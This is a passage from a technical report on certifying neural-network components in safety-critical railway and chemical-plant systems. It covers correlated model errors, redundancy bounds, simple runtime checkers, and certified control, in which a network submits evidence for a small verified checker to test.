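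Researchers have more data on language models, which show the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three leading models and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

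Correlation of this kind severely limits what extra models can add. If n estimates have errors of equal size and correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. At that level, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

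For two channels that either detect or miss an obstacle, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that applies directly to the train:

probability that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.04, a module's miss rate is 0.0016 + 0.0384ρ, so a correlation of only 0.04 nearly doubles it. Among language models judging whether claims were true, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. With a correlation of 0.26, a module would miss about 1.2 per cent of obstacles, seven times the assumed rate.

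They also found that pairing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the rate was 8.9 per cent across families and 9.8 per cent within them. With another method, the rate was slightly higher across families. Adding a more accurate second model can help more than adding one from a different family.

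None of these language models detects obstacles, so their correlations cannot replace measurements on a railway. But the correlations make independence a poor starting assumption, and the object detector results support the same conclusion.

### What different sensors, data and methods can gain

Channels share fewer errors if different things make them fail. Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on images from five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. The detector was wrong in all five views for 9.7 per cent of objects. When five different detectors used a single view, all five were wrong for 4.4 per cent. Moving a camera slightly can reveal an object behind a post, but the scene and the light stay the same.

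Adding a different kind of sensor makes more difference. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, do not depend on daylight, so a person in dark clothes at night may not be hard for them to detect. Gleirscher and colleagues expect such sensors to reduce the hazard rate further, but they do not measure by how much. Heavy snow can still affect several sensors at once, and developers who never considered a cable hanging over the track may have left it out of the training data for every sensor.

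Separate training data help only where the sets have different gaps. Two railways may both have few images of people in grey clothes at dusk, because such encounters are rare. The conventional channel avoids this problem because engineers write its rules, but low contrast can make those rules fail too. If one channel were simple enough, engineers could argue that it never fails, but image processing is far from that simple.

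Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers stop relying on chance to make versions differ. Hardware designers search for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them. For the train, engineers could collect the obstacles that all channels miss, find what they have in common, and add a sensor or training images for that condition. They would then need to test the new version from the start.

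Redundancy can be very useful even when failures are not independent. If 1 per cent of module misses are common to all three modules, the six channels together miss about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ of all obstacles, 2,500 times fewer than a single channel. On the well-fenced line, where a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, that gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, well within the SIL 4 limit. Engineers could show that the whole system meets the limit by testing it on 30,000 representative encounters, which it would have about a 60 per cent chance of completing without a miss.

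### The cost in false stops

Any channel that can stop the train can also stop it unnecessarily. At one false alarm per million images, a single channel would do this about every 28 hours, and six channels with independent false alarms about every four and a half hours. More diverse channels cause more unnecessary stops, because channels that share fewer errors raise their false alarms at different times.

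The networks could often disagree in practice. In Nagao and Machida's experiment, a single detector was right on 80.6 per cent of objects, but all five were right on only 62.8 per cent. On about a third of objects, at least one detector was right and at least one wrong. A train that braked at every such disagreement would make little progress, although detectors built for railways should do better than these general-purpose ones.

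A majority vote would avoid most false stops but could also outvote the only channel that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of 15 language models, shows this effect. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Peleska and colleagues suggest a compromise for the freight train, letting two of the three modules decide. If the modules are independent, this raises the dangerous failure rate from 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which misses the SIL 3 target. They would therefore improve the channels first. Each channel's miss rate would have to fall from 4 per cent to about 2.5 per cent for SIL 3, or about 1.4 per cent for SIL 4. If 1 per cent of misses are common to all three modules, however, the compromise raises the failure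 rate only from 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Stopping for every disagreement then adds little safety relative to the delays it causes, because shared misses dominate.

### What the railway standard accepts

Even a convincing failure rate would not be enough to certify the freight train design under current European railway standards. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, allows this use of redundancy only against random hardware faults. They assume that development to SIL 4 leaves no dangerous errors in the conventional hardware and software, but accept that a trained network will still have some. They therefore propose to certify the obstacle detector under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products under which a safety case can account for errors from imperfect training.

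Their calculation still relies on a rule from EN 50129 under which designers need not detect triple faults. They apply it because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. The rule belongs to the same part of the standard as the restriction to random hardware faults, so it is doubtful whether it covers three networks that miss the same obstacle.

The restriction has a sound technical basis. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy that protects against wear does not automatically protect against design faults in software.

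## Putting a simple checker in charge

A second network makes a poor backup because it tends to fail on the same inputs as the first. A pressure limit is a better backup because it is simple enough for engineers to check completely. Designers can therefore let a network run the plant and leave safety to a small, conventionally engineered checker that can override it. The network can then make mistakes as long as the checker catches the dangerous ones in time.

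Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, explains that the methods in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, so engineers have to enclose a network in a system that they can analyse. The general name for this is runtime assurance. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, note that such systems often switch between an advanced controller and a safe one. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. A similar design, the safety shield, replaces individual unsafe commands and otherwise leaves the network in control.

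### One cycle in the reactor

Suppose that a network adjusts the reactor's feed and cooling water to get as much product as possible. The checker is the high-pressure trip, which has its own transmitters and shutdown valves. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network reads the temperatures, flows and pressure and proposes a command, such as raising the feed from 80 to 90 per cent.
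2. The checker compares the pressure on its own transmitters with a fixed limit.
3. If the pressure is below the limit, the network's command goes to the feed valve.
4. If the pressure has reached the limit, the checker closes the shutdown valves, whatever the network has proposed.

The network cannot move the limit or reopen the valves. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, requires that a plant normally stay in its safe state after a trip until someone resets the system (IEC, 2003).

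The safe envelope is the set of conditions under which the checker does not intervene. Here the envelope is a single number. A shield would also calculate how the proposed command would affect the pressure, and could refuse the command without stopping the plant. That means fewer shutdowns, but the checker then has to contain a model of the reactor, which gives engineers more to verify.

### Room to react

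The limit has to be well below the pressure that endangers the vessel, because pressure keeps rising while the trip acts. Suppose the vessel is safe up to 20 bar and the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar a second. The trip takes 0.5 seconds to respond and the valves take 3.5 seconds to close. After that, the material already in the reactor can add another 1 bar, and the transmitters may read 0.2 bar too low. The highest acceptable limit is then

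20 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 3.5) − 1 − 0.2 = 16.8 bar.

The 0.5 bar a second figure must hold for the worst command the network could give. A conventional controller would rarely open the feed fully and shut off the cooling water at the same time, but a network might. If that raised the pressure by 2 bar a second, the limit would have to fall to 10.8 bar, and the plant might no longer be able to run at a useful pressure. Engineers could instead fit a narrower feed pipe, so that no command can raise the pressure that fast.

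A train can use the same design, with a network choosing the speed to save energy and a conventional onboard computer making sure the train stops before a red signal. At 120 kilometres an hour, with a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared and two seconds before the brakes act, the train needs about 860 metres to stop. If the network may be accelerating the train at 0.5 metres per second squared during those two seconds, the computer has to allow about 910 metres. Railways already have SIL 4 onboard computers that supervise speed, so the network would need no SIL for this task.

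### A bound that does not need independent failures

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much a very simple second channel adds to a safety claim. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system had to achieve a PFD no worse than 10⁻³. It has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

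In the chemical plant, the complex channel could be a network that predicts a runaway from temperatures and flows and shuts the reactor down early. The simple channel is the pressure trip. Let p_A be the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the trip is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design makes it fail. There are four possible combinations:

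| | Trip perfect | Trip imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Network handles the demand | Safe | Safe |
| Network fails on the demand | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

The system can fail only in the last case. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect trip fails every time the network does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that the network fails and the trip is imperfect. Whether the trip is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, which does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that the trip is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the network will fail on the next demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

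system PFD ≤ p_A × p_B

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain the step with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (2017). The first urn holds a ball for every demand that could arise at the plant, and a ball is black if the complex channel fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every program that the same kind of team could have produced for the simple channel by the same process, and a ball is black if that program is faulty. A draw from one urn does not affect a draw from the other.

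If the network fails on one demand in 100 and the trip has a 0.5 per cent chance of being imperfect, the bound is

10⁻² × 5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is inside the SIL 4 band of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. About 300 demands without a failure would support the network's share of this claim with 95 per cent confidence, whereas a direct test of the SIL 4 limit takes 30,000. Each demand has to be a complete episode, from the moment the plant leaves safe operation until it shuts down. Zhao and colleagues warn against counting every control cycle as a demand.

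With two ordinary channels, engineers would also need to know how often both fail together. The bound for a possibly perfect trip already covers the worst case for joint failures. Among 1,000 separately developed trips, about five would be imperfect. Even if those five failed on exactly the same demands as the network, each of their systems would fail on one demand in 100, and the average probability of failure on demand across all 1,000 systems would be 5 × 10⁻⁵.

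This average covers 995 systems that design faults never defeat and five that may be no better than SIL 1. If a company installs the same trip design in all its plants, either all of them have the flaw or none does. An assessor who needs every plant, not just the average, to meet SIL 4 has to treat the 0.5 per cent as the chance that the claim is false.

The bound also leaves out hardware failures. If the trip has a 5 × 10⁻⁴ chance of being out of order for reasons unrelated to the network, the total rises slightly to 10⁻² × (5 × 10⁻³ + 5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The limit on how much credit a plant may claim for the network is a bigger obstacle. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) says that, under the second edition of IEC 61511, a control system that does not comply with the standard can count for a risk reduction factor of at most ten. If that rule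 applied, p_A would be 0.1 however well the network performed in tests, and p_B would have to be below 10⁻³ for SIL 4.

### What the assessor still has to believe

Nobody can measure p_B by counting, because there is only one trip. The assessor has to judge it from evidence such as a precise specification, a proof that the code meets it, and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. If testing or analysis reveals a fault during the assessment, the channel can no longer be claimed perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace all of it.

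The assessor does not know p_A exactly either, which reintroduces some dependence. If the network fails in testing, the assessor may doubt that the developers understood the process, and therefore doubt the trip as well. Suppose the developers are equally likely to have understood it well, with p_A = 0.002 and p_B = 0.001, or badly, with p_A = 0.018 and p_B = 0.009. The averages are 0.01 and 0.005, as before, but the average of the products is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

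Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the assessor's probability that both channels share some basic fault:

system PFD ≤ C + p_A × p_B

An overlooked side reaction that raises the pressure faster than the valves can close would be such a fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit recommended in Britain for claims about common causes in civil nuclear systems. The total in the example is then 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is within SIL 4, but it would fall outside if the assessor set C at 5 × 10⁻⁵ or more. C also limits the benefit of improving the channels. If p_A and p_B are both 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸, but the claim for the whole system still cannot be better than about 10⁻⁵.

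Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids C by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's PFD is below 10⁻⁸. This holds no matter how the two beliefs depend on each other, but the remaining doubt of up to 15 per cent is a lot for a SIL 4 claim.

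Perfection is also hard to support by testing, because a trip with an extremely small PFD would pass the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask only that the trip be "quasi-perfect", with a PFD below some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that the trip's PFD is above ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and the other figures unchanged, this gives 6 × 10⁻⁵. Testing can help to support such a claim. It takes about 300,000 demands without a failure to show a PFD below 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence, and at ten simulated demands a second, the trip's logic can get through those in a little over eight hours.

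### False trips

The bound covers only missed demands, not false trips. When either channel can shut down the plant, their false trips add up. If the trip channel also never causes a false trip, all the false trips come from the network. A plant can avoid these by using the network only as an optimiser that cannot shut anything down, but it then loses the early warning.

The consequences of a false trip depend on the system. A reactor loses a batch, but an aircraft can lose its instrument displays in an emergency. On 12 May 1997, the displays of an Airbus A300 went blank for a while as its pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees a second, which its designers considered implausible, so it treated them as a sign that a data connection had failed. The system automatically reset the connection,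 which blanked the displays. The roll rates were real, but the monitor had worked exactly as specified, so no proof of its code would have prevented the error.

Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

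### A controller with no SIL

When a network runs the plant, its own errors cause many of the demands on the trip. Suppose it makes a dangerous error once in ten years, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and the trip has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The hazard then occurs at a rate of

1.14 × 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

or about once in 20,000 years. That is within the SIL 4 range for continuous operation, although the trip is only SIL 3 and the network has no SIL at all. It also suits the process industry, where IEC advises plants to avoid single SIL 4 functions as far as reasonably practicable.

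The standard limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary controller to be. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the standard's committee, reads out the current rule in a podcast. Engineers may not assume that a plant's control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years, so assuming one failure in ten years is just within the rule. Since 10⁻⁵ is also the upper limit for SIL 1, a controller assumed to fail less often would count as a safety system, and engineers would have to build it as one.

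Marszal considers the figure pessimistic for conventional control loops, but nobody can assume a network is as good. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* summarises the conditions in IEC 61508 for leaving a controller unrated. Among other things, engineers have to demonstrate the failure rate they allow for and identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes. They can list the wrong commands a network might give, such as too much feed or too little cooling, even though they cannot list everything that might cause them. To demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous errors occur no more than once in ten years, they need about 30 plant-years without one. Thirty plants could provide that in a year while their trips protect them.

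The multiplication assumes that demands are rare, at most about one a year, and have nothing to do with the condition of the trip. With the same trip, different error rates give these results:

| The network errs dangerously | Product of demand rate and PFD, per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Once a year | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| Once a month | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

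The last figure is too high if the trip's PFD comes entirely from hidden hardware faults. With a yearly test, a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ such faults an hour, and they cannot cause hazards more often than they occur. That maximum rate is still above the SIL 4 range. This limit doesn't apply to a design flaw in the trip, which can cause a hazard every time the network creates the conditions that trigger it.

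The product is far too low if the network and the trip can fail for the same reason. Suppose they share a pressure transmitter, which sticks at a low reading 10⁻⁷ times an hour. The network then raises the real pressure to correct the reading, and the trip doesn't activate because it receives the same low reading. This fault alone causes hazards about 17 times as often as calculated. IEC forbids sharing a device like this unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

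Littlewood and Rushby include shared parts in a formula for a monitored controller:

hazard rate ≤ M + F × P

M is the rate of dangerous failures in anything the controller and checker share, F is the rate at which the controller errs dangerously, and P is the probability that the checker is imperfect, including through hardware faults. Even if M is zero and the network errs dangerously only once in ten years, P has to stay below about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4. If the trip's PFD covers only hardware, it takes up 5 × 10⁻⁴ of this, which leaves at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the assessor's doubt about the design. That is towards the demanding end of the range Littlewood and Rushby find credible.

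They leave C out of this formula because a controller and a checker have such different tasks that the assessor's doubts about them should be unrelated. This is less convincing for the reactor, where an unknown side reaction could both cause the network to make an error and raise the pressure too fast for the trip. The network may also cause such a reaction itself, since it searches for more productive settings and could find conditions that the trip's designers never considered.

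### Designs under test

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a design the German research institute developed for the Japanese company Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. In a simulation, a robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a person who entered its workspace in various ways. A component trained by trial and error planned the arm's path. The engineers added an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of measures that protected, monitored and checked the component while it ran.

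The engineers compared the measures in 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure made the system safer, and combining them all worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the learned planner would have finished safely, but the engineers judged the lost production acceptable. The test is good evidence that such an envelope helps, but it cannot establish SIL 4, because even 10,000 scenarios without an unsafe outcome would support a failure limit no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁴ per scenario.

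Yang and Wang tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed this requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which supports an upper limit of 3.6 per cent on its false-alarm rate in such conditions.

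In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute the misses to a gap in the monitor's rule and propose adding another rule. The bound for a possibly perfect checker cannot apply to this monitor, because it is known to be imperfect. The monitor relies largely on the detector's own output to check it, whereas the reactor's trip measures the pressure directly.

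### Cheaper proofs for the checker

For a long time, p_B was limited by how hard it was to prove software correct. Formal verification took years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem.

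As Kleppmann notes in *Prediction* (2025), it does not matter much that a language model wrote the proofs, because a small verified program rejects any invalid ones.

The proven properties are narrower than those a trip needs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that test programs finish without crashing, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment. A trip that never crashes could still compare the pressure with the wrong limit. But a trip's full specification is short, and its code is far smaller than many of those libraries. If AI can verify code on that scale, proving a trip's logic should take little enough effort to become routine. The assessor's remaining doubts would then mostly be about the specification, the transmitters and the hardware.

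### Where a checker can take charge

The design needs a safe state that the checker can reach from anywhere in the envelope. Reactors and trains can stop, and ships can often do something similar. Christian Agrell of DNV, which certifies ships, writes in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) that autonomous vessels should be able to enter a safe state when important functions fail. Agrell recommends independent monitoring and fixed limits that AI cannot cross.

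An aircraft has to keep flying, so a Simplex design for one needs a backup controller that can fly it when the monitor shuts off a faulty system. Ladkin describes NASA experiments in which a neural network translated the pilots' commands into engine thrust, to control an airliner that had lost its normal flight controls. Switching off that network would not have made the aircraft safe. The envelope must include only conditions from which the backup controller can recover.

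The checker also needs enough time to work. If a reaction can burst the vessel before the valves close, no limit on the measured pressure is low enough to prevent this, and the plant needs other protection, such as a relief valve or a smaller quantity of reactants.

The checker also has to stay switched on. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted an automatic braking system, but Ladkin reports that it was disabled in favour of Uber's own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Derbyshire notes that in process plants, the second edition of IEC 61511 requires operators to set a maximum time for bypassing a safety system and to provide other protection during the bypass.

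Finally, the checker must be able to measure the hazard without relying on the network. Pressure and speed are easy to measure with conventional instruments. Radar or lidar can detect a person on the track, but a simple rule cannot reliably distinguish that person from a bush beside the line. If only a network can recognize the hazard, the checker has no independent measurement to compare with a limit.

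## Making the network show evidence that can be checked

When only a network can recognise the hazard, a simple monitor tends to brake either too often or too rarely. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from driverless cars. In falling snow, some of the laser beams from a car's lidar scanner bounce off nearby snowflakes. A simple monitor might brake whenever at least 10 per cent of the beams return from within the stopping distance. Heavy snow could then stop the car on an empty road, and the monitor would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10 per cent of the beams. Software that filters out the snow would solve both problems, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

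The alternative, certified control, relies on the fact that finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A difficult sudoku can take an hour to solve, but someone can check a completed grid in a minute without knowing how it was solved. They only need to confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the grid agrees with the digits printed at the start.

In certified control, the network must submit a certificate with its proposed action, such as driving on. The certificate contains the sensor readings that support the action and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. A small checker tests the certificate against fixed rules and stops the vehicle if the certificate fails. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the network can choose which readings to include but cannot alter or invent them. Signing and verifying 100 lidar points took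 1.4 milliseconds with the fastest method that Jackson and colleagues timed, though their lidar experiments did not yet include signatures.

### A lidar certificate in snow

If a laser beam returns from a point 60 metres away, nothing blocked the straight line to that point. Enough such beams, close enough together, show that no obstacle above a certain size lies within the stopping distance. The lidar certificate works like this:

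1. The controller removes the points it takes for snowflakes and sorts the rest into horizontal rows.
2. It proposes to drive on and submits the rows as a certificate.
3. The checker tests that every point is at least the stopping distance away.
4. It tests that the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs.
5. It tests that no gap between neighbouring points or rows exceeds a fixed limit.

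Suppose neighbouring points can be at most 10 centimetres apart, and the controller mistakes a branch 30 centimetres wide for snow. Without the branch's points, the certificate has a hole 30 centimetres wide, so it fails the last test and the car stops instead of hitting the branch.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a model car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted certificates when the path was clear apart from confetti, and rejected them when the controller had wrongly filtered out the cables. The snow filter was conventional software, but a network could replace it without changing the checker. The controller had 2,162 lines of code, mostly from general-purpose libraries, and the checker had 32. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that those 32 lines apply the rules correctly.

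The rules themselves also have to be right, and the published argument understates how tall an obstacle must be before a beam is certain to hit it. The height given is the spacing between rows plus the distance a point may stray from its row. That distance should be counted twice, because the points in one row can be too low while those in the row above are too high. With rows 20 centimetres apart and a permitted deviation of 5 centimetres, the gap can therefore reach 30 centimetres, rather than the 25 given by the argument. Jackson and colleagues used an automated solver to check the argument for up to 99 points, but only for points along a single line.

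A larger gap lies close to the car. The beams fan out from one scanner, so beams that span the whole lane at 50 metres span only a tenth of it at 5 metres. A person who steps into the lane just ahead of the car can therefore be outside the region the certificate covers. Both problems can be corrected, but proving the code correct would not reveal either.

### Lane lines in a camera image

A single pixel is much weaker evidence than a lidar reading. For lane lines, Jackson and colleagues have the controller submit the camera image and two curves showing where it places the lines. The checker first tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on American freeways. It then picks out the bright or sharp-edged parts of the image and compares the shape of each curve with its half of the image at each position. A line passes only if the best match is strong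 enough and lies on the proposed curve.

In recordings from cars that used openpilot, a driver-assistance system with a neural network, the checker caught several cases where the network had misplaced the lines. One check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a car on the road. The checker also rejected correct answers when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the lines.

Accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous. Jackson and colleagues describe an image in which a car seems to have mistaken sunlight along a concrete barrier for a lane line. The checker rejected that image, but they concede that other bright bands might pass both tests. They therefore added lidar points to show that each line lies on the ground. On the model car, the lidar check exposed a strip of tape on a raised platform that looked like a lane line in the camera image. But the controller also had to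 find the plane of the ground, which the checker could not verify.

### CLEARSY's "track free" detector

The French company CLEARSY, which designs railway safety systems, applied certified control to trains in a study for the International Union of Railways. As Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes it, the train has two forward-facing cameras, and the system has to report how far the track ahead is free:

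1. A neural network finds the track in a camera image and outputs its path.
2. A safety controller looks for rails along both sides of that path in the second camera's image.
3. The controller tests whether the path fits two parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with curves and slopes that a railway can have.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the path and sends this to the train. If it cannot confirm a free track, it sends 0.

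The developers trained the network on 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Henon concludes that the approach works in this case, but gives no figures for how often the controller accepted a clear track or rejected a blocked one. The slides mention a "SIL objective" for the controller without naming a level, and say that the approach could make it possible to reach the highest levels. They also describe the work as a proof of concept, and the cameras measure long distances poorly.

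CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety depends on the controller alone. Its argument starts from the requirement that the reported distance always be shorter than the real free distance. This requires that the formulas and code are correct, the hardware is safe, and any path the controller accepts is really free. Railway engineers have established methods for the formulas, code and hardware. In *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, Lecomte (2025) reports developing the controller with the B method, a technique for deriving programs from a mathematical specification, and running it on a safety-grade computer. That work is still in progress and does not cover certification.

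It is much less certain that an accepted path is free. Henon argues that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train. A car or a fallen tree across the track would hide the rails, but a person standing between them might not. If the camera is 3 metres above the rails, the ground visible beside the head of a person 1.8 metres tall is two and a half times as far from the camera as the person is. At that distance, the gap between the rails looks as wide as a 57-centimetre gap would at the person's position, so a person in the middle of the track can leave both rails in full view. The slides do not describe any check of the space between the rails.

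Suppose that one obstacle in 100 leaves both rails visible and that a train meets an obstacle every 100 hours. If the controller accepts the path in each such case, it fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times an hour, ten times the limit for SIL 1, even if its code and hardware are perfect. Designers could prevent these failures by also requiring lidar evidence that the whole space the train will pass through is clear.

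### Confirming a railway signal

Shunting signals are easier to check than obstacles because they have a fixed design. The German research project KI-LOK studied both. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) conclude in the project's final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)*, that nobody can define correct obstacle detection mathematically. For three shunting signals, however, project members wrote a definition that fits on half a page.

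The checker in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) relies on the fact that the three signals each show two similar shapes and differ only in the angle of those shapes. At 0 degrees they mean stop, and at 45 or 90 degrees the train may proceed. The network reports which signal it has detected and where. The checker cuts out that part of the image and looks for two separate outlines of similar size and direction, within 18 degrees of the expected angle.

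A follow-up with new images, Roßbach and Leuschel's *Certified control for train sign classification* (2025), measured how well this works. Roßbach and Leuschel pasted 74,935 signals, many of them deliberately blurred, darkened or noisy, into pictures taken from trains, and tested networks of three sizes:

| Adjustable numbers in the network | Wrong detections | Wrong detections accepted | Correct detections | Correct detections accepted |
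|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| 11.2 million | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| 25.9 million | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds. The checker accepted only two of the 30,619 wrong detections but rejected 9 to 19 per cent of the correct ones.

If the test images were independent, two misses in 30,619 would show with 95 per cent confidence that the checker misses at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the network's errors. But the images come from a small number of original pictures, so they are not independent. If that limit did hold, and a network mistook one stop signal in 100 for permission to proceed, at most about two in a million stop signals would get past both the network and the checker. This calculation uses the checker's record on the network's own errors, so unlike the calculation for the freight-train detector, it does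 not assume that the two fail independently. For a train that meets one stop signal an hour, the SIL 4 limit is 10⁻⁸ per signal, which is 200 times stricter.

The checker also does not catch signals that the network misses. It examines only the locations that the network reports. To find a missed signal, it would have to search the whole image, which is the task that required a network in the first place.

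### Five hundred journeys through a shunting yard

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, used the network and the checker to control a simulated train, and found that missed signals mattered a great deal. Their formal model of a shunting yard, written for the B method, tracked the train, the points and the signals. At each step, the program passed the network a real video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. Then it either moved the train or, one time in four, changed something in the yard, such as a signal.

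They also tested a safety shield that used a map of the signals. It ignored signals reported anywhere else and stopped the train if the network found none where the map showed one. Each combination of measures ran 500 times:

| Shield | Detections the checker tests | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) | Correct detections used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 100% | 6.4 | – |
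| No | All except stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | – |
| No | All | 63.2% | 221.2 | 2,335 |
| Yes | None | 82.8% | 247.8 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 8,929 |
| Yes | All | 63.0% | 216.8 | 2,094 |

The two perfect scores are of no practical use because the network soon reported a stop signal that was not there, and the train never moved again. With either the shield or the full checker, the train made progress but often got into danger.

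Adding the full checker to the shield raised the share of dangerous runs from 17.2 to 37 per cent, although the checker rejected every false detection. Gruteser and colleagues traced the increase to signals that first gave permission to proceed and then returned to stop. The shield's condition was met once the network had found the signal. If the network then missed the change to stop, or the checker wrongly rejected the new detection, the train ran past the signal.

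The checker was particularly poor at confirming stop signals. The published rules may explain part of this, because they require the angles of the two shapes to agree within 20 per cent instead of within a fixed number of degrees. Shapes at 41 and 49 degrees therefore pass for a signal at 45 degrees, but shapes at 2 and 3 degrees fail for a stop signal, which should be at 0.

The checker should not have been able to reject stop signals, because doing so is dangerous. But exempting them only brought the result back to 80.4 per cent, about the same as using the shield alone. Most of the remaining danger therefore came from signals that the network had missed.

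### Moving only on positive evidence

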